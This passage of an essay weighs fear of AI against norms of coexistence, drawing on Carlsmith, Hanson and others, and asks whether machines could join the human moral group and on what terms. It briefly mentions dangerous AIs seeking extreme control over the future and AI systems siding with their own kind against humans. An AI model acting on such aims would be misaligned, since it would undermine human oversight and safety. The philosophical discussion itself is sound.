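Many people who want humans to unite against AI are afraid of it, and fear may be a better reason than dislike. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) is about how agents with different values should treat one another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Carlsmith writes that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that the logic is far from airtight, but adds that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

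The argument mentions species, but the newcomers are frightening because they have both power and different aims. A stronger troop of chimpanzees that wanted the same forest would also be dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of "othering" the machines, or treating them as outsiders whose values deserve no say in the future. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, finds parts of this criticism unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

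The discomfort comes from what Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. People who feel it don't expect a clever being to be good, so they may want extreme control over the future. But in the story told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, dangerous AIs also want extreme control, though in pursuit of different goals.

Carlsmith also sees that this mistrust can spread to other people. No two humans have identical values, and if small differences matter enormously once someone has enough power, a stranger with that power may be almost as frightening as a machine. An evangelical who dreads a future shaped by a godless AI might also dread one shaped by atheists. Fear of different values is easier to defend than fear of a different species, but it does less to unite humans, because humans can fear each other's values too.

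Carlsmith suggests drawing on the norms that already let people with different values live together, such as respecting boundaries and cooperating where they can. A person could follow these norms with an AI whose goals seemed pointless, and still fight one that broke them. Carlsmith does not think gentleness alone is enough, citing, among other examples, Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent his summers among them in Alaska until one killed him.

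Williams thought that if humans and aliens were too different to share a life, the best they could do might be to agree not to attack each other and to live apart. It will be hard to live apart from AI that runs in people's phones and power stations. Loyalty alone would not help the two sides agree either, because an AI system loyal to its own kind would have as good a reason to side with machines as we have to side with humans.

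### Opening the group to machines

Humans could instead let some machines join their group. Grau's answer about the silicon neighbours implies that membership need not depend on what someone is made of. We would still count those neighbours as human because they had grown up, worked and mourned alongside everyone else. On that basis, an AI system that had shared people's lives for decades might come to belong, while a newly built one with the same abilities would not. On Savulescu's view, both could join if they had the right capacities. Either way, once the group included machines, the contrast with them could no longer hold it together.

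People who put humans first can object that this would weaken the protection human standing gives people, which depends on nobody having to earn it. If machines could earn that standing by reasoning well, somebody might apply the same test to the man with dementia, who would fail it.

Allowing two ways into the group would easily answer part of this objection. Every human would belong by birth, and machines could belong by showing certain capacities. Many countries already treat citizenship like this, requiring immigrants to pass a test that people who inherit citizenship never take. Singer would rightly call the first route speciesist, so it needs a defence like Williams's.

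The number of AI members is a bigger problem. Suppose a power cut leaves a town able to supply either a hospital with 100 patients on life support or a data centre whose 10,000 AI members would be lost without electricity. If all members have equal claims, the data centre gets the power because it has 100 times as many members, and its owner could have made that 1,000 times as many by copying the systems the night before. Copying could create extra votes just as easily. Humans would formally keep their standing but lose much of the protection it gives them.

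But membership doesn't have to bring every right at once. Children have strong protection against cruelty but no vote. People could protect machines from mistreatment without giving them an equal claim on the hospital's electricity or counting them as "us". Grau's position allows this, since he holds that being human matters morally without saying how much, and accepts that a non-human animal could sometimes have equal or higher status.

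The comparison with children works only while the machines can't argue their own case. Williams observed that oppressed people come of age when they begin to speak for themselves, and that animals never will, so humans will always act as their trustees. A machine might learn to speak for itself, and it could then ask why it still had a child's rights.
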